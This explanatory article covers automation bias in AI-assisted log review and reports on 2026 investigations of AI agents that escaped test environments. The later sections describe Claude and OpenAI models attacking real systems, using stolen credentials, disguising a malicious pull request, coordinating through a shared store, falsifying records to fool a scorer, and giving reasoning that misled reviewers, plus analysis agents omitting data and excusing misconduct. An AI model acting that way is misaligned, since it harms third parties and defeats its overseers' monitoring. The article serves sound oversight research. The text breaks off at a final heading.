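# AI-assisted review of large data logs and human error in investigations

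## How AI-assisted log review works and where errors enter

AI-assisted log review uses machine-learning tools to search, rank or summarise records that are too numerous for people to read. A log is a system's time-ordered record of events or actions, such as the sign-ins on a company's servers or the commands that a program ran. Investigators apply the tools to security logs, seized documents, databases of fingerprints and faces, and transcripts. A transcript is the log of one AI agent's run, with its actions and, where the developer keeps it, its written reasoning. Some of the tools are themselves AI agents, called analysis agents, which read records and report on them to investigators.

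An investigation can miss a relevant record, by failing to find it or wrongly dismissing it, or raise a false alarm by treating an irrelevant record as relevant. Investigators adopt AI review tools mainly to reduce misses by tired or overloaded readers. It is unclear whether the tools reduce the total number of errors or shift them to the choice of data, the tool itself, or the judgment of people who accept its output too readily. The answer may differ between stages of the work.

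### The five stages of a review

A review begins when someone chooses which machines, accounts, phones and dates to collect data from, often before anyone knows what happened. If the collected data does not include a relevant record, the review will miss it. This is a scope error, and searching the same data again cannot fix it. It is also hard to notice, because a tool's output looks much the same whether or not a server is missing from the input.

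Next the tool filters or ranks the records that the investigators collected. A filter drops every record that scores below some threshold, while a ranking puts the likeliest records at the top and people read down the list until their time runs out. A flagged item is a record that the tool marks for human attention. The tool can miss relevant records and flag irrelevant ones, and recall and precision measure these errors. Recall is the share of all relevant records that a review finds, and precision is the share of flagged items that are relevant. Lowering the threshold raises recall and usually lowers precision, so investigators find more relevant records but have more to read.

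The number of false alarms depends partly on the base rate, the share of all records that are relevant before any search. Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, credit the researcher Axelsson with formalising this problem for security work. When real attacks are rare, even a highly accurate classifier produces more false alarms than analysts can handle. They cite a measurement from one large operation in which about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a true attack.

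In many tools, a language model then reads the flagged items and writes an account of what happened and in what order. The account can leave out the one line that mattered or include an event that no record supports. Ndichu and colleagues recommend the rate of such hallucinations as a standard measure for these tools. A summary may also lead people to check less closely. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) describes an experiment on dashboards for selecting job candidates, in which highly aggregated displays made users verify less. Their decisions did not get worse, so the reduced checking is a warning sign rather than an error.

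The fourth step is human checking, in which the analyst opens the flagged items, compares them with other evidence, and confirms or dismisses each one. Fatigue can make an analyst dismiss a real find. A more specific danger is automation bias, the tendency to let a machine's output replace one's own search and judgment. It can lead to omission errors, in which a person misses something because the tool did not flag it, and commission errors, in which a person acts on the tool's wrong output despite evidence against it. A person can have this bias without strongly believing in the machine. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (2026), an article on the ethics of the subject, uses the term "weak automation bias" for users who rely only on a system's cues or the absence of them.

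Finally, the investigators draw a conclusion, such as that an intruder reached only certain machines or that a suspect was near the scene. At this stage they often err by reading too much into a lack of findings. A review that found nothing about the mail server is good evidence that nothing happened there only if the server's log was in the data and somebody has measured the tool's recall, for instance by having people read a sample of the unflagged records. Investigators may also base further inferences on a false alarm that the checking stage missed.

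### A worked example with a million entries

Suppose a log of 1,000,000 entries holds 100 relevant ones. The numbers in this example are invented, though the base rate of 0.01% happens to match the one in the security measurement above. Twenty of the 100 are in a source that nobody collected. The tool flags 10,000 entries, including 72 of the other 80 relevant ones. An analyst reads all 10,000 and confirms 54 of the 72. To keep the arithmetic short, the analyst reads the entries themselves rather than a summary.

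The review has found 54 of 100, so its recall is 54%. Of the 46 misses, 20 are scope errors, 8 are the tool's and 18 are the analyst's. The overall figure is a product of three shares:

recall of the review = 0.80 (collected) × 0.90 (flagged) × 0.75 (confirmed) = 0.54

The tool's developer could truthfully advertise a recall of 90%, since the tool flagged 72 of the 80 relevant entries it was given. An investigator who reported that figure as the recall of the whole review would be badly wrong. Only 72 of the 10,000 entries the tool flagged were relevant, a precision of 0.72%, or about 138 irrelevant entries for every relevant one. Precision is this low because relevant entries are so rare in the log, even though the tool wrongly flags only about 1% of the irrelevant ones.

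It also magnifies the effect of small lapses by the analyst. If the analyst wrongly accepts one in a hundred of the 9,928 irrelevant flagged items, the results will include about 99 false alarms and 54 true finds, so nearly two thirds of the confirmed entries will be wrong.

Without the tool, the same analyst reading 10,000 entries at random would see about one relevant entry and might not recognise it. To match the 54 relevant entries found with the tool, at the same 75% recognition rate, the analyst would have to read nine tenths of the collected entries. At ten seconds an entry, that would take roughly 2,500 hours, compared with 28 hours for the flagged items.

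The tool also changes where misses occur, and therefore where effort is best spent. Someone reading entries at random misses nearly everything because the entries stay unopened. With the tool in place, a perfect analyst would add 18 finds in this example. Collecting the absent source would add between 13 and 14, if the tool and the analyst did as well on it as on the rest. Perfecting the tool, which gets most of the attention, would add only 6.

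Now let haste cut the analyst's confirmations from 75% to 50%.

| Relevant entries remaining | Careful analyst | Hasty analyst |
|---|---|---|
| In the whole log | 100 | 100 |
| In the collected data | 80 | 80 |
| Among the flagged items | 72 | 72 |
| Confirmed | 54 | 36 |

The investigation finds 36 and misses 64, and the analyst now accounts for more than half of the misses. The tool has not changed, and its recall on the data it received is still 90%.

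The effect of haste is less clear than the table suggests. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias in computational pathology, describes the evidence on time pressure as ambiguous and suggests that the effect may depend on the task. Romeo and Conti report an experiment in which people with less time to decide were more influenced by the AI's answer, although in tasks such as spatial reasoning they resisted it better even when hurried. An analyst who responded to haste by relying more on the tool would confirm more of the 72 relevant items but also more of the 9,928 irrelevant ones.

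The analyst's 18 misses are close to the opposite of automation bias, because the tool was right and the analyst overruled it. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) names both failings as limits of using AI as an adviser, since people frequently ignore accurate advice and also rely too much on inaccurate advice. Any automation bias in the example would be among the accepted false alarms and the tool's 8 misses. Even those 8 count as omission errors only if the analyst would have noticed them without the tool. Finding out how often that happens requires comparing how people handle the same events with and without a machine's help.

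### The founding experiment on automation bias

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reported that comparison in a simulated flight task. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, describes the design and results in detail. Only half of the 80 undergraduates had an automated monitoring aid. Each student used a joystick to keep a moving target aligned with a symbol for the aircraft. They also had to press a button whenever the aircraft passed a marked point on a map, and other buttons when gauges moved into a red zone. There were 100 such events over eight trials of just over eight minutes each.

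For the aided group, messages on the screen announced events and recommended a response. The experimenters told these students that the aid could fail but that the gauges and other instruments were always accurate. They deliberately made the aid fail at 12 of the 100 events. At 6 it gave no message, and at the other 6 it gave a directive that the instruments contradicted.

Of the 6 events that the aid did not flag, the aided students missed an average of 2.44 (41%), while the unaided students missed 0.18 (3%). The aid also gave 6 wrong directives, and the aided students followed an average of 3.92 of them (about 65%), even though the correct reading was in front of them. Nearly a quarter followed all six. The unaided group received no directives, so it has no matching commission rate.

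In Skitka's NASA report, the aided students responded correctly to an average of 88.67 of the 100 events in a session, and the unaided students to 83.68. According to the abstract of the 1999 paper, the unaided participants out-performed the aided ones, but that fits only the 12 events where the aid failed. On those events, the aided group made more than 6 errors and the unaided group almost none. On the 88 ordinary events, the aided group made about 5 errors and the unaided group about 16. Based on these means, the aid removed roughly 11 errors per session and added roughly 6.

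This balance depends on two of the experimenters' choices. They counted any button press, right or wrong, as noticing a silent event, which is a more lenient rule than the one they used for ordinary events. They also set the aid's failure rate at 12%. If people's behaviour stayed constant, the aid would stop giving a net benefit at a failure rate of about one event in five. Their behaviour would probably change, though, because people tend to notice when a tool fails that often.

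Overconfidence in the aid probably doesn't explain the errors, because the students underestimated its accuracy. On average they thought that it announced about 81% of events, when the true figure was 94%. The students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds. This suggests that the division of labour contributed more to the errors than overconfidence did, though correlations among about 40 students can't settle the matter.

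These participants were undergraduates earning course credit, but professional pilots have also acted on a false message. Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) describes trials in which pilots flew simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco and received a false engine-fire message. The researchers had reminded them beforehand that five other indicators of fire were available, yet virtually all the pilots shut down an engine. In the questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots wrote that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

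The experiment applies only partly to log review. The unaided students had a 3% error rate because they had four gauges and a map to watch and could see everything that mattered, but nobody can view a million log entries that way. The commission result applies better, because an analyst who opens a flagged item is in much the same position as a student with a directive on the screen and a gauge beside it. However, the students could check the gauge at a glance, while checking a log entry may take an hour.

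### What the reviews concluded

Two reviews covered the later research. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) examined studies of automation bias and of complacency, which here means watching an automated system less closely than one should. Researchers had usually treated the two separately, but Parasuraman and Manzey linked them through attention. They argued that complacency appears when people have several tasks at once and the manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. By this account, complacency was likely in the flight simulator, which required constant joystick work. An analyst with several open cases and a long queue of flagged items is in a similar position.

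Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011) reviewed 74 studies in *Automation bias*, concentrating on health care, where decision-support software advises doctors on diagnoses and prescriptions. They found that most studies showed better overall performance with the software, but that researchers often failed to recognise the new errors it could introduce. They estimated that wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26% in relative terms, so if 20 decisions in 100 would have been wrong anyway, about 25 would be wrong after bad advice. They also proposed a strict measure of automation bias that counts only cases in which a person first judges correctly and then switches to the system's wrong answer. This excludes cases in which the person would have erred alone, which would make the bias look larger than it is.

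Romeo and Conti reviewed 35 experimental studies from January 2015 to April 2025, with 19,774 participants in all. Eleven of the studies were about health care and five about national security. The bias appears in most of them, and some of the effects are much larger than 26%. In one study, 30 physicians read electrocardiograms alongside an automated diagnosis. When that diagnosis was wrong, the accuracy of specialists in training fell from about 85% to 42%, and that of the other physicians from 86% to 27%. But the automated diagnosis was wrong half the time in the condition with a single suggestion, so the study is better evidence of how people respond to a wrong answer than of how often they would meet one.

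Goddard and colleagues listed both experience and confidence as protection against automation bias. Romeo and Conti find broad support for professional experience in newer evidence, but confidence seems to help mainly when the person also has expertise. They also report three studies that found no automation bias. In one of these, on decisions about teachers' employment, people followed the algorithm selectively, when its advice matched a stereotype they already held. An analyst with a favoured suspect may make the same error in an investigation, accepting the flagged items that fit and dismissing the rest. The analyst then uses the tool's output to support a view formed beforehand.

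In another study from the same review, which is directly relevant to logs, users found it harder to detect that an AI had missed a target than that it had raised a false alarm, probably because only a false alarm gives the analyst a record to examine.

The size of automation bias is still uncertain. *A Systematic Review of Artificial Intelligence and Automation Bias in Radiology* (2026) pooled five studies and found an odds ratio of 4.89 (95% confidence interval 2.14 to 11.18), meaning that wrong AI output multiplied the odds of a wrong reading by almost five. The interval is wide, and the source is a conference poster. An odds ratio also looks larger than a relative risk when errors are common, so the figure can't be compared directly with the 26%. More reassuringly, *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a scoping review,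 cites studies in which people agreed with wrong recommendations less often than with right ones, so they were exercising some judgment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that automation bias persists with AI tools and that its size appears to vary with the task, the interface and how far users are accountable for the result. Much of this research comes from medicine and may not carry over to log review, because an analyst with ten thousand flagged entries has a different job from a doctor with one scan.

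### People alone, and Bainbridge's ironies

One position is that people working alone miss far more, and that automation bias is tolerable given the large gain. The million-entry example and the overall scores in Skitka's experiment support this. Less obviously, so does the work of Bainbridge, the best-known critic of automation. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) cited laboratory studies of vigilance to argue that even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching a source on which very little happens for more than about half an hour, and concluded that an automatic alarm has to monitor for rare abnormalities. A log with one relevant entry in ten thousand is such a source. The realistic alternative to the tool is therefore a person who reads a small fraction of the log and whose attention drifts. Comparing the tool with a tireless reader of the whole log overstates how well people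 do.

Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote about control rooms in process plants and on flight decks. Bainbridge argued more broadly that designers who regard operators as unreliable automate whatever they can and leave operators the tasks they could not work out how to automate, an arbitrary collection that includes the hardest ones. Meanwhile, operators' physical skills deteriorate without use, and they retrieve knowledge efficiently only if they use it often. They also acquire that knowledge through practice and feedback, so classroom teaching is a poor substitute. Bainbridge noted a concern that the automated plants of the day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have.

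The operator must also supervise a machine that the company installed because it does the job better than the operator. If the computer weighs more factors than a person can, and does it faster, the person can't check its decisions one by one and can judge only whether they look acceptable. Bainbridge called this an impossible task. Plants had long made operators write down readings to keep them attentive, but this doesn't help much because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The last irony is that the most successful automatic systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

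Analysts learn what normal network activity looks like by reading a lot of ordinary traffic. If a tool takes over that reading and shows them only what it flags, their sense of what is normal may weaken. They would still have to judge the ambiguous cases, and only they would be in a position to suspect that the tool had missed something. Kalache (2026), in *AI handles incidents, engineers lose touch with their systems*, makes a similar argument about software outages, predicting that average repair times will fall while complex failures take much longer to resolve. Kalache is a practitioner who offers no data for this forecast and works for a company that helped build the kind of incident simulations the post recommends.

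Log review may suffer less from this than a control room does. Most of the difficulties Bainbridge describes come from speed, because an operator must take over a failing process within minutes without a feel for its current state. An investigator can usually stop and read the surrounding entries. The tool also gives the analyst far more practice at recognising relevant entries. In the example, an analyst who reads 10,000 flagged items sees 72 relevant ones, compared with about one in the same number of random items. However, the analyst loses exposure to the unflagged entries.

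The two positions are compatible on the total number of misses, which in the example falls from about 99 to 46 with the tool's help. Bainbridge's argument gives no reason to doubt a fall of that kind. The disagreement is over which records are still missed. The tool's 8 misses matter little if they are random, but they may matter more than the 54 records it finds if they are entries that an intruder deliberately made look ordinary. An analyst who has stopped reading ordinary traffic is poorly prepared to spot such entries.

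## Anthropic's search for breaches in its own test records

In the summer of 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, twice searched its test records for cases where a model had broken into real computer systems. AI tools did much of the searching. The July search found three incidents and missed a fourth. A far larger search, finished by early September, found all four and no others as severe.

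### The July search

According to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic began its review on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs to find out whether Claude had also reached the internet from environments that should have been sealed. A run is a single test session in which a model works on a task in a controlled environment that logs its actions (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on the first day and had identified the three incidents by the end of the second. It began notifying the affected organisations on July 27 and published its findings on July 30.

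All three incidents happened during capture-the-flag exercises built by Irregular, an outside firm. In these exercises, the model has to break into a machine on a fictional network and retrieve a hidden piece of information. According to the prompt, Claude had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry that programmers use to install Python software, and 15 real systems ran it. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and compromised one company's application.

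Those six runs were about one in 23,500 of the 141,006 total. Without AI tools, Anthropic would probably not have found any of them that week. The three transcripts it later studied most closely each contain about 1,300 to 2,100 actions. Even if a person needed only ten minutes per transcript, reading all 141,006 would take about 23,500 hours, or roughly twelve working years. The earliest of the three incidents dated from April, and the two victims Anthropic managed to reach had noticed nothing. In about a day, the July search found three incidents that Anthropic would probably have missed if it had left most of the transcripts unread.

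### The transcripts that the search left out

The fourth incident came to light in August, while Anthropic was assembling transcripts to share with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on September 9, explains that the company had relied on an "agentic search", carried out by an AI agent, because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose quickly. The search missed a set of transcripts from test runs that also turned out to have internet access. When Anthropic scanned the set, it found that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into a third party's machine in January.

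Anthropic doesn't say how large the missing set was or why the search left it out. The agent may have overlooked a storage location or misjudged which evaluations could reach the internet, or somebody may have given it an incomplete list. Any of these would be a scope error. The July reviewers could have read every flagged item in full and still not found the January transcript, because it was not among the 141,006.

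Multiplying the shares found at each stage, as in the million-entry example, gives:

recall of the July search = 3/4 (in the data) × 3/3 (found) = 75%

Four incidents are too few to calculate a precise rate, and the count includes only those Anthropic has found since. But the one known miss was due entirely to the choice of data.

Here, unlike in the million-entry example, the agent may have helped to choose the data. If it decided which transcripts to examine, it made the scope error, and the people who read its results may have had no list of the transcripts it skipped.

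In its July report, Anthropic described the 141,006 runs as ones "where Claude could have obtained internet access", but in its September report it described them as transcripts in which "we believed" Claude could have. To select the right runs, Anthropic had to know which test environments had an internet connection, and the incidents had happened because nobody knew that.

Two checks might have caught the error. The January run took place in the same Irregular environment as the other incidents, and the model found the same route to the internet that the internal research model later used. Once the July reviewers knew about that route, they could have asked for every run that had used the environment. They could also have compared their list of runs with network logs, which record even unexpected outgoing connections. In July, Anthropic acknowledged that it and Irregular could have reviewed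 transcripts or network logs more thoroughly, though it was explaining why they had not noticed the incidents sooner.

The miss may have caused harm. The Opus 4.6 version had gained administrator access, collected further credentials, read one person's personal information and changed settings to make the machine easier to enter. The machine's owner learned of this weeks later than a complete July search would have allowed. But a slower search would have delayed the warnings to the other victims. Publishing early was defensible, and Anthropic described the July report as its current understanding. However, the report did not mention that the company had relied on an agentic search, so readers had little reason to doubt that the list of runs was complete.

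### A search of 481 million transcripts

After finding the January incident, Anthropic expanded the search about 3,400-fold, to roughly 481 million transcripts. These included all transcripts from its Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous capabilities, and transcripts from many evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity. They also included records from reinforcement learning, in which models train by trial and reward, and logs of subagents, which are helper agents started by another agent.

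In the first stage, Anthropic searched for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses and web addresses. This flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 1.9% of the total, and Claude reviewed those in the second stage. Anthropic reports that the search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

This design avoids the weakness of the July search because its first stage looked for traces of a connection in the transcripts themselves, and so did not depend on anyone's belief about which environments were sealed. A model normally has to use an outside machine's address to attack it, so the filter's recall is probably high. Its precision is very low because addresses also appear in a lot of harmless text. The four incidents comprised seven runs, fewer than one in a million of the flagged transcripts.

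People could not have read all 9.2 million transcripts, which would take about 770 working years at ten minutes each. Claude must therefore have dismissed nearly all of them, and people could have checked only a small fraction of those dismissals. Anthropic does not report how many transcripts Claude escalated, how many of those were false alarms, or whether the search found less severe cases.

Anthropic had already found all four incidents before it began the huge scan, although The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* presents the scan as necessary to find them. The January incident surfaced because the company was preparing transcripts for an outsider, and a scan of the missing set was enough to identify it. The article is still right that a legal duty to report incidents has little effect if it begins only when a company knows about them.

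### How much four out of four proves

The four known incidents are a weak test of the wide search's recall. If the search has a true recall of *r* and finds each incident independently, the chance that it finds all four is *r*⁴.

| True recall | Chance of finding all four known incidents |
|---|---|
| 90% | 66% |
| 75% | 32% |
| 60% | 13% |
| 47% | 5% |

Setting *r*⁴ = 0.05 gives *r* ≈ 0.47. At 95% confidence, the result is therefore compatible with a recall as low as about 47%, at which the search would miss slightly more than half of all such incidents. This is a one-sided bound, and a two-sided 95% interval would start near 40%. The calculation is the author's, not Anthropic's. By the same method, the search would have to find all 29 of 29 known incidents to support a claim of at least 90% recall. Counting the seven runs separately would raise the bound to about 65%, but four of those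 runs attempted the same exercise and attacked the same company, so they are not independent tests.

The calculation also treats the four incidents as a fair sample of everything the search might have missed, which is doubtful. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models' 'biased reasoning'* reports that Irregular built all four evaluations. Anthropic also already knew about the incidents when it ran the wide search. If staff chose the signs of internet access or wrote Claude's instructions with these cases in mind, the search was almost certain to find them again. Finding them would then reveal little about its recall for a different kind of incident, such as one in an ordinary programming test.

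The wide search found no new case of similar severity. Even if its recall was low, this is fairly good evidence against many more incidents of the known kind, but poor evidence against one or two. With a recall of 47%, the search would miss a single remaining incident about 53% of the time, but it would miss all of four remaining incidents only about 8% of the time.

Having people read a random sample of the unflagged records would not settle the question, because breaches are so rare. If they read 3,000 of the 472 million transcripts that the first stage dropped and found no breaches, the rate could still be as high as 0.1%, or about 472,000 transcripts. Planted test cases would be more informative. Anthropic has built simulated versions of the incidents to test newer models. It could add transcripts of similar runs to the data, without telling the designers of the search what they look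 like, and count how many the search flags.

In July, Mythos 5 attacked a real project on the code-hosting site GitHub during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* describes how the model submitted malicious code and invented identities to put pressure on the project's maintainer. The attack failed. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the model had internet access by design in this case. The company left the case out of its September report to analyse it separately. Anthropic does not state whether the 481 million transcripts included AISI's. If they did not, other outside testers may hold relevant records that the wide search did not cover.

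### What the models believed

In the July report, Anthropic also misinterpreted transcripts it already had, an error that a wider search could not have prevented. The company wrote that Claude had believed the real systems were part of a simulation, and it judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that runs a model in a test. Anthropic had taken the models' written reasoning, which often described the internet as simulated, largely at face value. In September, it withdrew the claim and wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said. It again cited its wish to disclose quickly.

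Several experiments led to the change. Researchers showed the outputs that Mythos 5 had received during its incident, one at a time and without context, to separate instances of the same model. Those instances classified 79% of the outputs as likely to have come from real systems. In the original run, the model clearly labelled the evidence as real in only three places in its reasoning, or about 1% of its actions.

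The researchers also replayed the run from just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package, changing the evidence it saw. When there were stronger signs of a real system, the share of replays in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the test environment stayed at about 45%. If a belief in the simulation had been driving the attacks, they should have become rarer as that belief weakened. An unambiguous statement that the host was on the public internet stopped the original upload plan, although in 22% of those replays the model looked for a simulated way to upload the package instead.

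Anthropic was also somewhat encouraged in July by the internal research model, the newest of the three, which stopped its attack after recognising that its target was real. When researchers replayed the transcript from that point, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of cases. The July reviewers had only one transcript, so they could not tell how unusual its outcome was, though they did warn that three isolated incidents were not a controlled comparison. Their account of Opus 4.7 held up better, since they had already reported that the model recognised the company as real and carried on.

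The misreading resembles a commission error, except that the reviewers accepted the account given by the AI under investigation rather than the output of the tool that searched the records. A model's written reasoning can also mislead an automated reviewer.

In the September analysis, Anthropic relied heavily on language models to classify the outputs of its experiments and could not check every classification by hand, so it has more confidence in comparisons between conditions than in any single rate. Its tools for examining a model's internal activity gave only weak hints that Mythos 5's statements differed from its internal state, and its researchers sometimes disagreed about what the evidence meant. Anthropic also overstated one incident at first, writing that the internal research model had penetrated several neighbouring systems. It corrected this a day later, saying the model had tried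 to enter several and succeeded with one.

### METR's investigation and other laboratories' logs

METR has agreed to investigate the four incidents independently. Under the agreement, it can examine transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and speak to employees, who may share confidential information. This access could help uncover further scope errors, because METR can ask for data that Anthropic did not think to search. The initial agreement runs for eight weeks and can be extended.

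METR does not appear to have published any findings on the incidents by early November 2026. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5, concerns how much AI is speeding up the company's research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* notes that this assessment is separate from the investigation of the hacking incidents. For the assessment, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. If similar redactions apply to the incidents, METR may be able to judge whether Anthropic's search was complete but not to show readers the evidence for its judgment.

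METR also scanned its own evaluations and reported in *Update on Security at METR* (METR, 2026) that this initial scan had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties. It promised a more detailed account. Anthropic's July search is a reason to treat the result of any initial scan as provisional.

Less is known about OpenAI's search of its older logs. According to Reuters' *OpenAI finds evidence other AI agents escaped containment* (2026), the company and outside experts examined log data from earlier in the year and found other escapes. One source described the escapes as limited and said none of the agents was thought to have left OpenAI's network. Reuters could not establish how many escapes there were or when they happened. OpenAI does not appear to have published the size or method of this search, and Google does not appear to have published a comparable review.

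The lack of a published incident is weak evidence that a company's logs contain none. Reuters' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude* mentions that Reuters had discovered that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German-language wiki and other sites. OpenAI had chosen not to disclose the hijackings until Reuters made them public.

Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that an OpenAI team noticed in late May that models were using a software vulnerability to reach the open internet. This was more than a month before the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI later conceded that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. People at the company had already seen the activity in May, so a better search would not have helped with it.

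## The outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, then spent six days on OpenAI's premises working out what the agents had done and why. They had far too much material to read themselves, so they had AI agents read most of it. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the results and lists many of the mistakes these analysis agents made.

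The attack grew out of ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must use one specified software flaw to break into a program and retrieve a hidden "flag". Starting on July 7, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on it, each meant to work alone. An estimated 30 to 40% of the target programs cannot be broken into by the intended route, and agents with impossible tasks began to look for ways to cheat. They found that they could leave messages for one another in a shared software store. Between July 8 and 13, about 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. About 95% of the agents involved were instances of an unreleased research model. Nearly all the others were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offers to the public.

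### Six days with 1,300 transcripts

On July 29, OpenAI agreed to an investigation of seven questions, mostly about what the agents did, how they reasoned and how they worked together. The company set the period as June 26 to July 13. The investigation did not cover the agents' intrusion into OpenAI's own systems after July 13, or how the behaviour had arisen in training. OpenAI could delete confidential details from the published report. According to the report, the company removed nothing important to the conclusions, apart from deletions noted in the text.

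The investigators ended up with about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and 1.2 million entries from the message board. Most of the entries were fragments of files, so there were far fewer separate messages and files. The transcripts were the larger problem. Albergotti (2026) estimates in *Humans can't fight AI with AI* that they contain about as much text as 10,000 typical novels, which would take one person about 30 working years to read at six hours a novel. The estimate is probably low, because it implies roughly a million tokens (words or parts of words) per transcript, and many ran to several million.

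By the last visit, OpenAI let the investigators run up to 400 million tokens a minute through GPT-5.6 Sol, or a billion tokens in two and a half minutes. They used about $400,000 of free API credits (credits for running a model through its programming interface), or roughly $300 per transcript.

The investigators ran twelve "sweeps" over the full set of transcripts, each with a single question, such as whether an agent had attacked Hugging Face or deceived a person. GPT-5.6 Sol read every transcript one section at a time, listed the most relevant entries, explained each one and rated its importance from 1 to 5. Another analysis agent then read the top-rated entries and a random sample of the others, often with helper agents of its own, and wrote up its conclusions. The investigators mostly read these write-ups and the excerpts in them, so most of what they saw had already been selected twice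 and explained by AI. They also read some passages that they picked at random or that OpenAI's researchers recommended.

This work corrected at least one important error about the agents' motive. The investigators found that the agents already had a way of producing the flags. The agents wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating, and most of those who joined the attack hoped to learn how the scorer worked. In July, most people believed that the agents wanted to steal the solutions to their tasks, a view reflected in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The journalist behind the newsletter Platformer wrote that the investigation had corrected a mistake he had been making since the attack. Hugging Face could hardly have established the motive from its own server logs, because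 the agents' reasoning was in OpenAI's transcripts.

Three people reading a few dozen transcripts by hand might also have found the motive, since many agents wrote about it, but they could not have counted the participants or followed projects that ran across hundreds of transcripts.

### The errors that came to light

An analysis agent left a large amount of the data out of an early draft figure, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Such an omission is as hard to see as a scope error, even though the records were available. Another agent reported a number of made-up differences between two sets of transcripts. Invented differences are easier to catch, because anyone who looks for them in the transcripts will fail to find them.

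The investigators asked an agent to search all the transcripts for anything interesting. Many of its claims did not hold up when checked, though it also found some real conflicts between agents. A search for one type of automated message returned 351 entries, most of which the investigators expect to be false alarms. The classifier that sorted messages by project kept confusing two kinds of cheating, so the investigators merged the two categories in their charts.

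The sweeps also missed things. About 7% of the transcripts contained falsified records. An earlier sweep for deception had not found these, possibly because it searched for attempts to deceive people, while the agents were mostly trying to fool the scorer. The investigators came across some examples in follow-up work and added a sweep for tampering, which found many more. A sweep for communication outside the main message board missed one of the channels that agents were using, but a sweep for message deletion found it.

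These misses matter most where the investigators report that something did not happen. They found three to six cases in which an agent briefly considered alerting a human and none in which an agent did so, but the second finding would be wrong if the sweep missed a single alert. They also concluded that agents only rarely seemed motivated to hide from people, while warning that their scans could have missed a few stronger examples. The count of 700 attackers also comes from a sweep, and the investigators do not appear to have published an error rate for it, but even if it were off by 10%, hundreds of agents would still have taken part.

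Wijk and colleagues expect that other errors remain. They do not say how many claims they checked by hand or what share failed, so their list shows what kinds of error occurred but not how common they were. They believe a reasonable human researcher with similar instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the errors.

### A misleading summary and its second opinion

One of the attacking agents used stolen credentials to submit a pull request to a private Hugging Face project. A pull request is a proposed change to a project's code, which the owners can accept or reject. The change was malicious, but the agent labelled it as temporary network diagnostics.

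Wijk and colleagues judge the analysis agent's account of this episode substantially misleading. They did not see the agent tell a direct lie, but it did not clearly state that the behaviour was malicious and deceptive. That omission left the reader with a version of events close to the one the attacker had wanted Hugging Face to believe.

The investigators then had a second analysis agent review the episode. It suggested that the first agent might have overstated the concern, because the attacking agent had approval from "the board". "The board" was the message board, so the approval came from other agents in the same attack. The second analysis agent added that, as far as the attacker knew, the project's owner might also have approved, though an agent using stolen credentials has little reason to think so.

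Albergotti cites the episode as a sign that people cannot yet rely on AI to keep AI in check. It is stronger evidence for the narrower point that a second opinion helps only if the two reviewers make different mistakes. If each reviewer excuses one malicious act in five and their errors are independent, both will excuse the same act for one malicious act in 25. If they always err on the same acts, both will excuse one in five, and the second review adds nothing. Two agents that run on the same model and read the same attacker's reasoning probably share many errors. In this case the second review did harm, since it moved further from the right answer.

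GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. People do this too, as Anthropic's staff did in July when they read their own models' written reasoning.

The investigators warn that the anecdotes their agents chose may make the attackers' reasoning look too innocent and may also exaggerate how impressive and well coordinated the attackers were. The first bias could have contributed to the finding that the attackers rarely tried to hide from people, and the second could have inflated the account of their large joint projects. The count of messages on the board is much more reliable because it came from simple text-matching rules.

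### Why the investigators could check so little

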